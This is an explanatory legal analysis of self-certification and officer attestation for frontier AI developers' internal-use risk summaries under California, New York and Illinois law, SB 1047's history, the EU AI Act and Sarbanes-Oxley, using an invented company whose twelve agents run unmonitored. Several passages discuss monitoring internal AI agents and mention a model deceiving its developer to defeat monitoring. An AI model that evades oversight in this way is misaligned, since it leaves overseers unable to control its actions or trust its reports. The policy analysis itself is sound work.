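# Self-certification and officer attestation as enforcement of AI developer obligations

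## What does an officer's signature add to a company's own report?

Self-certification is a regulated company's formal statement that it has met its obligations. Governments use it where officials cannot inspect everything, as with company accounts, exports and aircraft safety. Some regimes also require a named executive to sign the statement and answer personally if it is false. Lawyers call the signed version an officer certificate or officer attestation.

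AI developers have only recently had to report on themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and the heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. It must also periodically send a state agency a confidential internal-use summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models inside the company. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than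 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### Why the agency depends on the developer

Internal use means a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, for example to write code or run research, whether or not it also releases the model. Researchers define it differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does "privileged tasks" in the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition is more useful here because a model sold to the public may have quite different powers when its developer uses it internally.

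Those powers can be considerable. Customers use a model through a metered interface with filters and usage rules. Inside the company, according to Kwon and Casper, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. A model that uses tools like these to work through a task in many steps is usually called an agent.

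When a company releases a product, outsiders can learn how it behaves without the company's help. Customers complain, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors take the product apart. None of this happens when a system is used only internally, and there is no release date to prompt questions, so an agency learns roughly what the developer chooses or is obliged to tell it. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must give the regulator their trial protocols before testing begins. They also point out that an agency can use its power to demand documents about a system only if it knows the system exists, and it lacks that knowledge when the system is purely internal.

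Facts can also come out when an employee reports a concern or an accident forces a disclosure, though an accident report covers the failure and little of the months of ordinary operation before it. Developers sometimes invite outside experts in. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in 2026. California's law does not oblige any of them to do it again. The company's own account is therefore the main evidence an official has for most of what happens inside a developer.

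### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Larkfield, an invented developer, runs 400 agents that have access to its training code, the software it uses to build its next model. In its framework, Larkfield promises to monitor all of them, and in its latest summary to the state agency it wrote, "We monitor every internal agent that has access to our training code." But in August, a research team started twelve of the agents on a separate group of machines, whose logs never reach the monitoring system.

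**The duty to act safely** concerns the agents themselves. Larkfield broke its own framework on the day the twelve agents started work, and would have broken it even if nobody had written to the agency.

**The duty to report** covers whether Larkfield sends the summary. If Larkfield had monitored all 400 agents but sent nothing, it would have broken the law even though it ran the agents as promised.

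**The duty not to report falsely** concerns the untrue sentence in the summary. Larkfield could have reported truthfully that it monitors 388 of its 400 agents, while admitting that it had failed to act as its framework promised.

**The duty to vouch** concerns a person. Suppose a law required Larkfield's head of research to sign the summary and state that she had made inquiries and believed it was true. If she didn't sign, the company would be in breach even if all 400 agents were monitored. If she signed knowing about the twelve, she would have lied personally, as well as the company.

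An officer certificate makes executives answerable for dangerous conduct only indirectly, though people often propose it for that purpose. An executive who signs an accurate account of bad practice has certified truthfully. The certificate narrows Larkfield's options to monitoring the twelve agents, telling the agency about them, or having a particular person lie. The California Legislature placed the first three duties on the company and did not name anyone who must sign. Charnock and colleagues list in detail what a report on internal models should contain, but they also leave open who inside the company should handle it, because they think developers differ too much in structure.

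### What counts as a punishable falsehood, and who pays

A false statement alone is rarely enough for punishment. A prosecutor or regulator must usually also prove a state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter. If Larkfield's head of research had a list of the twelve agents on her desk when she signed, she knew the sentence was false. If an engineer had warned her that the logs looked incomplete and she signed without following up, she was arguably reckless. If she had never heard of the separate machines and did not ask, she was careless at most, and a law that punishes only knowing falsehood would not apply to her. The state AI laws also exempt false statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

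Many offences also require the falsehood to be material, meaning that it is capable of affecting the recipient's decision. A summary that gives the number of agents as 401 instead of 400 is false but almost certainly immaterial. A falsehood that hides twelve unwatched agents that can alter the next model's code is probably material, since an official who knew of them might well ask questions or call in the attorney general.

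Liability can fall on the company or on an individual. The California Legislature chose entity liability, where the company pays, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation that only the state's attorney general can seek. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the shareholders bear it. Personal liability falls on an individual, as a fine, a ban from office or a prison term. A company may find a way to reimburse an executive's fine, but the executive has to serve a prison term herself.

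### The offences that already reach an individual

An executive who lies to the government in writing already risks prosecution under general criminal statutes, even if an AI law doesn't mention executives. The California Legislature provided that its AI duties add to those under other laws. Which offence applies depends mostly on where the document goes and whether anyone swore to it.

The main provision for federal filings is the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally* (18 U.S.C. 1001). It covers any matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the federal government, with some exceptions for court proceedings and Congress. No oath is necessary. A person commits the offence if she knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document that she knows contains one, or conceals a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device".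 *False Statements*, part of a Department of Justice manual, puts the maximum fine for an individual at $250,000 or more. But Larkfield's summary goes to a state agency, so this section would not ordinarily cover it unless a federal body also had authority over the matter.

Under the California Penal Code's *Section 115* (2024), anyone who knowingly "procures or offers" a false instrument for filing in a public office in the state commits a felony. The law can therefore apply to an executive who has a junior colleague send the document. It is less clear what counts as an "instrument". According to the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *Procuring Filing of False Document or Offering False Document for Filing* (2025), courts have read the word broadly enough to include false bail bonds and fishing records, but have resisted extending it to every document in a public office.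 In the fishing case, the court asked whether the falsehood concerned a material fact, and whether either the law requires or permits the government to act in reliance on the document or the document materially affects other people's rights. A summary of AI risk might pass that test, though it is less obviously a legal instrument than a deed or a bond. If it passes, each false summary is a separate offence, so a company that reports quarterly could commit four in a year.

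New York has two degrees of the crime. The New York Penal Law's *Offering a false instrument for filing in the second degree* requires only that a person present a written instrument to a public office, knowing that it contains false information and knowing or believing that it will become part of the office's records. *Offering a false instrument for filing in the first degree*, the more serious crime, also requires an intent to defraud the state or one of its public bodies. An executive who hid the twelve agents merely to avoid embarrassment could argue that she did not intend to defraud the state.

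Perjury covers sworn statements and, where the law allows, unsworn statements made "under penalty of perjury". Signing a false letter without an oath or that declaration is not perjury. A legislature that wants perjury to apply to a report on internal use must therefore include the oath or the declaration in the report form. The New York Penal Law also has a lesser offence for documents that only appear to be sworn, *Making an apparently sworn false statement in the second degree*. A person commits it by signing a statement they know to be false, expecting it to be delivered with a jurat (the official's note that the signer took an oath), if it is then delivered with one.

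| Offence | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Federal false statement, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowing and willful | 5 years; 8 if the matter involves terrorism or certain sex offences |
| Federal perjury, 18 U.S.C. 1621 | Willfully stating a material matter that one does not believe true | 5 years |
| California false filing, Penal Code 115 | Knowledge that the document is false | 3 years, according to Shouse Law, a law firm |
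| California perjury, Penal Code 118 and 126 | Willfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false | 4 years |
| New York false filing, second degree, Penal Law 175.30 | Knowledge | 364 days (class A misdemeanor) |
| New York false filing, first degree, Penal Law 175.35 | Knowledge and intent to defraud the state | 4 years (class E felony) |
| New York perjury in a written statement that the law requires on oath, Penal Law 210.10 | Intent to mislead a public servant on a material matter | 4 years (class E felony) |
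| New York apparently sworn false statement, second degree, Penal Law 210.35 | Knowledge, without belief in the statement | 364 days (class A misdemeanor) |

### What the signature changes

Every offence in the table depends on what one person knew or believed, but in large companies knowledge is divided among many people. At Larkfield, the engineer who started the twelve agents never saw the summary. The lawyer who drafted it didn't know about the separate machines and copied the sentence about monitoring from the previous quarter. The head of research read neither the logs nor the draft. The agency therefore received a false statement about something important, quite possibly without anyone having lied.

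A required signature may help here in three ways. First, it gives one person a reason to inquire. Before signing the summary, the head of research has cause to ask for a list of every agent with access to the training code and have someone compare it with the monitoring logs, which would turn up the twelve in an afternoon. She may also ask the managers below her to sign assurances about their own teams, a practice known as sub-certification. Much of the benefit could come at this stage, before any falsehood reaches the agency and without involving a prosecutor.

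Requiring an officer's signature can also discourage scrutiny within the company. Charnock and colleagues mention a worry that pressure to publish details of internal governance could deter developers from examining their own practices closely, since they might have to disclose what they found. An executive whose liability depends on what she knows has an even stronger reason not to look. If the certificate states only that the summary is true "to my knowledge", she may be safest knowing very little.

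A signature may also remove the excuse of not having been told, but this depends on the certificate's wording. As well as a statement about the agents, the certificate can include one about the signer's inquiry, such as that she asked the responsible managers and compared the inventory with the logs. If she did neither, she knows that statement is false, even if she has never heard of the twelve agents. A prosecutor can then work from her diary and email instead of having to reconstruct what she understood about a monitoring system. An executive who did ask, but whose managers deceived her, still has an honest defence.

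Finally, a signature gives prosecutors a defendant. The general offences already apply to "whoever" makes or files the false document, but when a corporate report is unsigned, identifying that person can take a long investigation. The name on a certificate shows who made the statement to the agency, but not whether that person knew it was false.

None of this works without someone to enforce it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected voluntary certification to help with compliance, but thought it would probably fall short without government intervention, such as an authority able to identify and punish violations. Charnock and colleagues are less worried about false reporting. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks form a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim turns out to be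 wrong. But someone has to discover the error, and they accept that outsiders will find a report hard to check without access to the models and the systems around them. The signature gives Larkfield's head of research more to lose if the twelve agents are discovered, but it doesn't make anyone outside the company more likely to discover them.

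## What must AI developers report about internal model use, and who signs?

Large frontier developers must already send California an internal-use summary, and from January 1, 2027 they must send similar ones to New York and Illinois. None of the three laws requires a named officer to sign. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it.

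California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at the end of 2025, and on March 27, 2026 signed amendments that replaced its text. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. SB 315 goes further than the other two laws because it also requires developers to pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators in New York and Illinois otherwise reused much of California's wording.

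The California and New York laws could conflict with an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An executive order doesn't by itself suspend a state law, so developers still have to prepare their summaries.

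### What the summary must contain

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Laws in New York and Illinois use the same phrase. None of the three laws lists what the summary must cover, so a developer doesn't have to state how many agents it runs, what they can access, how it monitors them, or what has gone wrong since the last summary.

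The rules for released models are much more specific. When a large frontier developer makes a new model available to outsiders, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, because internal use doesn't count as deployment. Sharing a model with an outside party mainly for evaluation doesn't count either.

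The reporting clause also leaves a gap because it requires a developer to summarise "any" assessments it has made, but doesn't require it to make one. That duty comes indirectly from the developer's frontier AI framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The developer must then comply with that framework. It therefore largely decides how often and how thoroughly it assesses its internal models, which limits what its summaries can report. If Larkfield commits to one assessment a year in its framework, three of its four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new.

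The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than the California law. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these matters, while the California law refers only to "approaches". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers must provide the summaries from January 2027, when the law takes effect, but don't need a framework until January 1, 2028. Most of these companies will already have a California framework.

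The lack of required content limits what a signature could achieve. Larkfield wrote that it monitored every internal agent with access to its training code, which someone could check against the logs. But it didn't have to make that claim. It could instead have reported that it had assessed the risk from internal use and considered its safeguards adequate, and an officer could have honestly signed that without learning about the twelve unmonitored agents.

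### Who receives it, and who has to read it

In California, developers must send their summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify in writing. If Larkfield chose to report once a year, the office would have to argue that yearly reporting was unreasonable.

New York gives the state more control over the schedule. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified section on reports, the developer can request a different schedule, but the state has to agree to it. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. In Illinois, they go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer specifies the schedule and notifies both that agency and the attorney general in writing. The clause ends with "agreed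 upon by the Agency", but it is unclear whether this applies to the schedule itself or only to later updates.

California, Illinois and New York all exempt the summaries from public-records requests. California and Illinois also limit access to staff with a specific need to know, while New York limits it to authorised staff. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, since the office must also protect the summaries from unauthorised access, but a journalist could still argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

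There is good reason to keep these reports confidential, since a frank account of the weak points in a developer's monitoring would help a thief or a rival, and a developer that expected publication would write less. But confidentiality also keeps the reports from the people best placed to notice a falsehood. Larkfield's engineers, who know about the separate machines, will probably never see the sentence their company sent to the state.

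Officials might also never read the internal-use summaries closely. Each state requires officials to review reports of critical safety incidents, but none of the three laws requires them to review the summaries. California's office must publish a yearly report on incidents, with companies' names removed, but that report doesn't have to cover internal use.

Getting the summary to a prosecutor may take an extra step. In California only the attorney general can sue, but the developer sends its summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The law expressly allows the office to share incident reports and employees' reports with other parts of government, but doesn't list the summaries. The office may have other powers to share them, though a careful official could hesitate. New York's law allows the office there to send summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them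 to the attorney general. In Illinois the duty to protect the summaries applies to the attorney general as well as the agency, which suggests legislators expected both to hold them.

Incident reports fill only a small part of the gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and the reporting forms must cover whether the incident was associated with internal use. However, most reportable events involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkfield's twelve agents don't fall under this exception, because they deceived no one and were unmonitored only because a team put them on machines without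 monitoring. The summary is therefore the only one of these reports from which the state might learn about them.

### When a false statement costs the company money

The three states ban false statements in almost identical words. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own framework. The ban also covers statements outside official filings, so a blog post or a chief executive's interview could break it. In each state, though, the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a company below the $500 million revenue threshold faces no penalty under these laws for breaking the ban.

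None of the bans requires proof that anyone lied. State of mind matters only under the good-faith exception, which protects a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The New York State Senate's published text words this exception the same way as California and Illinois do. Larkfield's lawyer acted in good faith, having copied the sentence about monitoring from the previous quarter and honestly believed it. But the attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable to repeat a claim about 400 agents without asking anyone whether it was still true. Larkfield could then owe a penalty even if nobody had lied, whereas the criminal offences that apply to individuals generally require at least knowledge.

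There is a sensible case for the exception, because developers must judge what their models might do and the science behind those judgements is unsettled. Suppose Larkfield tests a model carefully, reports that it is very unlikely to evade monitoring, and turns out to be wrong. Punishing the company would encourage it to write summaries without conclusions. The exception becomes a problem if "reasonable" only means following the company's usual process, because a company with a poor process would then get the most protection. The laws also don't specify which side must prove good faith. The California Legislature did assign the burden of proof in another part of SB 53, where a developer accused of retaliating against an employee must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had a legitimate reason.

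California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from as much as $10 million in an earlier draft of SB 53. The New York legislature's 2025 bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) gives the final figures as $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also set maximums of $1 million and $3 million. In all three states the attorney general brings the case, and the New York and Illinois laws bar private lawsuits based on a breach.

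Suppose Larkfield puts the same false sentence in all four quarterly summaries it sends to California, New York and Illinois in a year, and the courts treat every summary as a separate violation. The maximum penalty in California would be $4 million. In New York and Illinois, it would be $1 million for the first summary and $3 million for each of the next three, or $10 million per state. Larkfield could therefore owe up to $24 million, plus whatever it owed for breaking its framework. The company would pay all of it, and the laws don't require the head of research or anyone else to contribute.

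### Does anyone have to sign?

The wording of the three laws suggests that no officer has to sign. The developer must "transmit" the summary, and the clauses on the summary don't mention a signature, an oath, a certificate or a responsible executive. The duty, the ban and the penalty all apply to the developer. Although New York and Illinois define "person" to include an individual, the person must also have trained a frontier model and meet the revenue threshold, and it is hard to see how an employed executive could fit that description.

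California and Illinois require a large frontier developer to let certain safety staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must share those concerns with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the concern accuses. If one of Larkfield's safety staff complained about the separate machines in August, the company's officers should have heard about it by November. That could be valuable evidence of what an officer knew, but no officer has to connect the complaint with the summary. New York has no equivalent because the final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

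New York and Illinois also require a separate disclosure statement, which works like a registration. The developer gives its names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. It must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). False information can cost the developer $1,000 a day until it corrects the statement. The main point of contact receives the state's questions but doesn't vouch for the truth of anything the company files.

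New York is the state that could most easily require a signature without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) gives the text of the new office's rulemaking power, which lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could argue that a signature serves that purpose by making a report more reliable. A developer could answer that the power is about obtaining more information, and that the legislature should decide whether to expose executives personally. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to be active because it has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and its cybersecurity rules already require senior executives to sign a yearly filing.

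California's office has less discretion, because SB 53 authorises it to make only regulations that accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. It could design a submission form with a space for a name, but that would fall far short of a certificate with legal consequences. Illinois lets its agency decide the form and content of the disclosure statement, but using a registration form to make an executive vouch for a risk summary would stretch that power.

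A company could also have an officer sign voluntarily, and the good-faith exception gives it some reason to. If Larkfield's head of research had checked the list of agents against the monitoring logs and kept a record, the company could much more easily show that any remaining error was reasonable. But the benefit would come from the checking, and Larkfield could keep the same record without anyone's signature.

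### The auditor's signature in Illinois

Illinois does require one signature, from an outside auditor. Starting in 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance "with the requirements of this Section". That section, section 10 of the Act, sets out the framework and internal-use summary requirements and the ban on false statements. The auditor must therefore consider whether Larkfield sent its summaries, and arguably also whether they were materially false or misleading. The audit report must include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

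This could work well in Larkfield's case. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. An auditor who checked the agents against the monitoring logs would find the twelve, and the report would have to describe and explain the problem and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people responsible for them and given those people enough authority. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to addressing who inside the company is responsible for the summary.

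The Illinois General Assembly included several protections for the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can impose security rules such as on-site review and limits on taking notes or copies. These rules protect trade secrets, but they could slow the work of reconciling hundreds of agents with their logs.

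The standard is also fairly loose. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. Larkfield monitored 388 of its 400 agents, or 97%, and an auditor might call that substantial compliance even if the other twelve were the ones that mattered most. An annual audit may also come too late, after the agents have finished their work and the next model is in use.

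Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings, and send a redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Larkfield's summary could itself be a misleading statement if it left out the twelve agents. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that makes a false statement. But the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, so any punishment would have to come from other law. The lead auditor certifies the result of the audit, and Larkfield's executives still don't have to certify anything.

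### How California lost the officer's signature

State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered internal use because the main duties applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training and evaluating it. A company would have had to comply before letting its own staff use a new model to write code.

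The drafts that the legislature debated in mid-2024 would have required each developer to send a yearly certificate of compliance to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign it under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, so this was a strong form of officer certificate.

The perjury clause became one of the main targets of the bill's opponents, who included the start-up funder Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Critics warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. Wiener correctly replied in an open letter in July 2024 that perjury requires a deliberate lie. An officer who honestly certified that the company had followed its protocol would not have committed perjury if a criminal later misused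 the model.

The critics could have made a better argument about the certificate's scope. It covered compliance with the whole section, which at that stage required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Nobody had settled how to show that, so a sincere officer could still have spent months explaining to investigators why she thought the assurance was reasonable. It is much easier to know whether 400 agents appear in a monitoring log than whether a company has met a broad safety standard, and a certificate limited to specific facts like that would have exposed honest officers to less risk.

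The amendments Wiener accepted in August 2024 removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a standard courts already applied in negligence cases. In the version the legislature passed, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would still have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, which the company would have sent to the attorney general. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed.

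That last requirement may have been more useful than the perjury clause. Larkfield's head of research would have had to either check something or invent a check before signing, and an invented check is relatively easy to disprove. California's general law on false filings might also have applied to a knowingly false statement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. He didn't cite the officer's signature as a reason, so the veto is weak evidence of whether California would have accepted a signature requirement in a bill with a different scope.

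Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53. SB 53 included the internal-use summary, which SB 1047 lacked, but not the officer's statement or the independent audits that SB 1047 would have required. The Illinois audit clause closely follows the one in SB 1047, including the lead auditor's signature and the assessment of senior personnel. However, the Illinois General Assembly didn't adopt SB 1047's ban on auditors knowingly misrepresenting material facts in their reports. MultiState reports that New York's legislators also considered audits but dropped them from the final act.

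### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act (2024) relies on a larger fine and also requires no personal signature. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The people who legally represent the company must supply the answer. A lawyer may answer for them, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

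Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives such an answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, about a hundred times what New York or Illinois could claim for a repeat violation. Negligence can also be enough under the state laws. The company still pays the fine, and the individual who supplied the answer does not personally certify that it is true.

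The European rule also applies only on request, so Article 91 does not require a provider to volunteer a quarterly account of its internal agents. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly attach to models placed on the EU market. The Commission could therefore ask Larkfield detailed questions about a model Larkfield sells in Europe, but it would have a much weaker basis for asking about one used only inside the company's California offices.

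| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What the company sends, and to whom | Who signs | Consequence of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Nobody named | Company pays up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Internal-use summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule that the office accepts | Nobody named; the office might try to add a signature by rule | Company pays up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
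| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 | Internal-use summary to the state emergency management agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule; yearly audit report | Nobody named for the summary; the lead auditor signs the audit report | Company pays up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| California SB 1047, mid-2024 drafts | Amended in August 2024 | Yearly certificate of compliance to a new Frontier Model Division | Chief technology officer or someone more senior, under penalty of perjury | Signer could face up to four years in prison for a deliberate lie |
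| California SB 1047, as passed | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Yearly statement of compliance to the attorney general | Chief technology officer or someone more senior, without the perjury clause | No criminal penalty in the bill; general law on false filings might apply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | In force | Answers to the European Commission's requests for information | The company's legal representatives or lawyers supply the answer; no personal certificate | Company pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

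## How does Sarbanes-Oxley certification work?

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US securities law, has required a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign two certificates with every quarterly and annual report to investors. No AI law now in force requires an executive to vouch for a developer's reports, but several AI developers belong to listed companies whose executives already sign these certificates. The certificates cover internal use of AI only if it is important to investors and the company discusses it, or should have discussed it, in one of those reports.

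### The executives who said they had not known

Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and the telephone company WorldCom followed in July 2002. Enron had moved losses into partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. WorldCom had recorded the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as investments, which overstated its profits by billions of dollars.

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress in February 2002 that he had believed the company was in good financial condition when he left. Bernard Ebbers, who ran WorldCom, later testified that he had not known about the fraud. A law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* (2003), noted that prosecutors had indicted nineteen Enron employees by then without tying Skilling or the chairman, Kenneth Lay, to the accounting fraud. Juries convicted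 Skilling, Ebbers and Lay in 2005 and 2006. Prosecutors could therefore convict such executives under existing law, but they first had to work out what each had known.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The law requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to state in writing, with each annual and quarterly report, what they know and what they have done to find out.

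### Section 302, statement by statement

Section 302 of the Act directed the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require the first certificate. The SEC issued the rules within a month, in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), and revised the wording in 2003.

The officer first certifies that she has reviewed the report. This is easy to do, but it is a statement about her own conduct, so it is false if she never opened the report.

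The officer then certifies that, based on her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The certification covers the whole report, including the description of the business and its risks. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In the third statement, the officer certifies that, based on her knowledge, the accounts "fairly present" the company's financial condition, results and cash flows. The SEC chose not to tie this to generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules for company accounts, so accounts that followed those rules would still not meet this standard if they gave investors a false picture.

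The fourth statement is meant to stop an officer from protecting herself by learning as little as possible. She certifies that she and her fellow signer are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", that they designed these controls to bring material information to their attention, and that they have evaluated how well the controls work and published their conclusions. She can still say that nobody told her about a problem, but she has already accepted responsibility for the process by which she should have learned of it.

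Disclosure controls are the procedures by which a company collects what it must report to investors and passes it to management in time. They cover more than internal control over financial reporting, which keeps the accounts accurate. If a customer in Dublin sued Larkfield, disclosure controls would get the news to the lawyers drafting the annual report, while internal control over financial reporting would stop someone from recording a Dublin sale twice. The SEC drew this distinction because it believed Congress wanted officers to certify material non-financial information too. The 2003 wording of the certification covers both.

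Finally, the officer certifies that she has told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and hire the auditor, about significant weaknesses in financial controls. She must also have told them about any fraud, "whether or not material", involving management or employees with a significant role in those controls. A $500 fraud by the person who checks the ledgers is too small to matter to investors, but it casts doubt on everything else that person has approved.

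Section 404 also requires management to publish an assessment of internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give a yearly opinion on those controls as well.

Section 302 carries no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can bring a civil case over a false certificate. In *SOX 302 Certifications*, Zito (2020) reviewed five years of SEC cases and found the agency reluctant to do so without an underlying fraud or serious accounting irregularity.

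### Section 906 and the word "willfully"

Section 906 requires a second, much shorter certificate for every periodic report that contains financial statements, and makes it a crime to sign the certificate falsely. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, both officers must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. The certificate's required content has no qualifier about the officer's knowledge.

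Knowledge comes back in the penalties. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* sets two levels:

| State of mind | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies, knowing that the report does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| Willfully certifies, knowing that the report does not meet the requirements | $5 million | 20 years |

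The only difference between the requirements for the two maximum sentences is the word "willfully", which criminal courts often take to mean that the person knew she was breaking the law. A finance chief who knows that revenue is overstated, but sincerely thinks the certificate is a formality, might therefore face the lower maximum. Probably few finance chiefs think that, so a prosecutor may be able to double the possible sentence with little extra proof. Even the lower maximum of ten years is twice the maximum for an ordinary false statement to the federal government.

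The penalty clause applies only to officers who certify, despite the section's title. An officer who refuses to sign commits no offence under that clause, although her company's report would then be incomplete.

The 2003 comment criticised Congress for creating two overlapping certificates, which it considered expensive and a trap for the unwary. Its more serious objection was that section 906 does not cover recklessness. An executive who ignores obvious warnings can do as much damage as one who lies, and the comment argued that criminal liability for recklessness would push executives to check. The argument has some merit, although courts already treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge. The harder case is an executive who had reason to ask and simply did not. For her, the section 302 statements about controls matter more than the threat of prison.

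### One figure's route to the signature

Suppose Larkfield has listed its shares. On December 1, its Dublin subsidiary sells a bank a year's access to its models for $24 million, and the bank pays upfront. Under US accounting standards, Larkfield can count only December's share, $2 million, as revenue for the calendar year. It can count the other $22 million only as it provides the remaining eleven months of service. But a clerk in Dublin records the full $24 million as that year's revenue. Larkfield is now on course to report a profit of $15 million for a year in which it lost $7 million.

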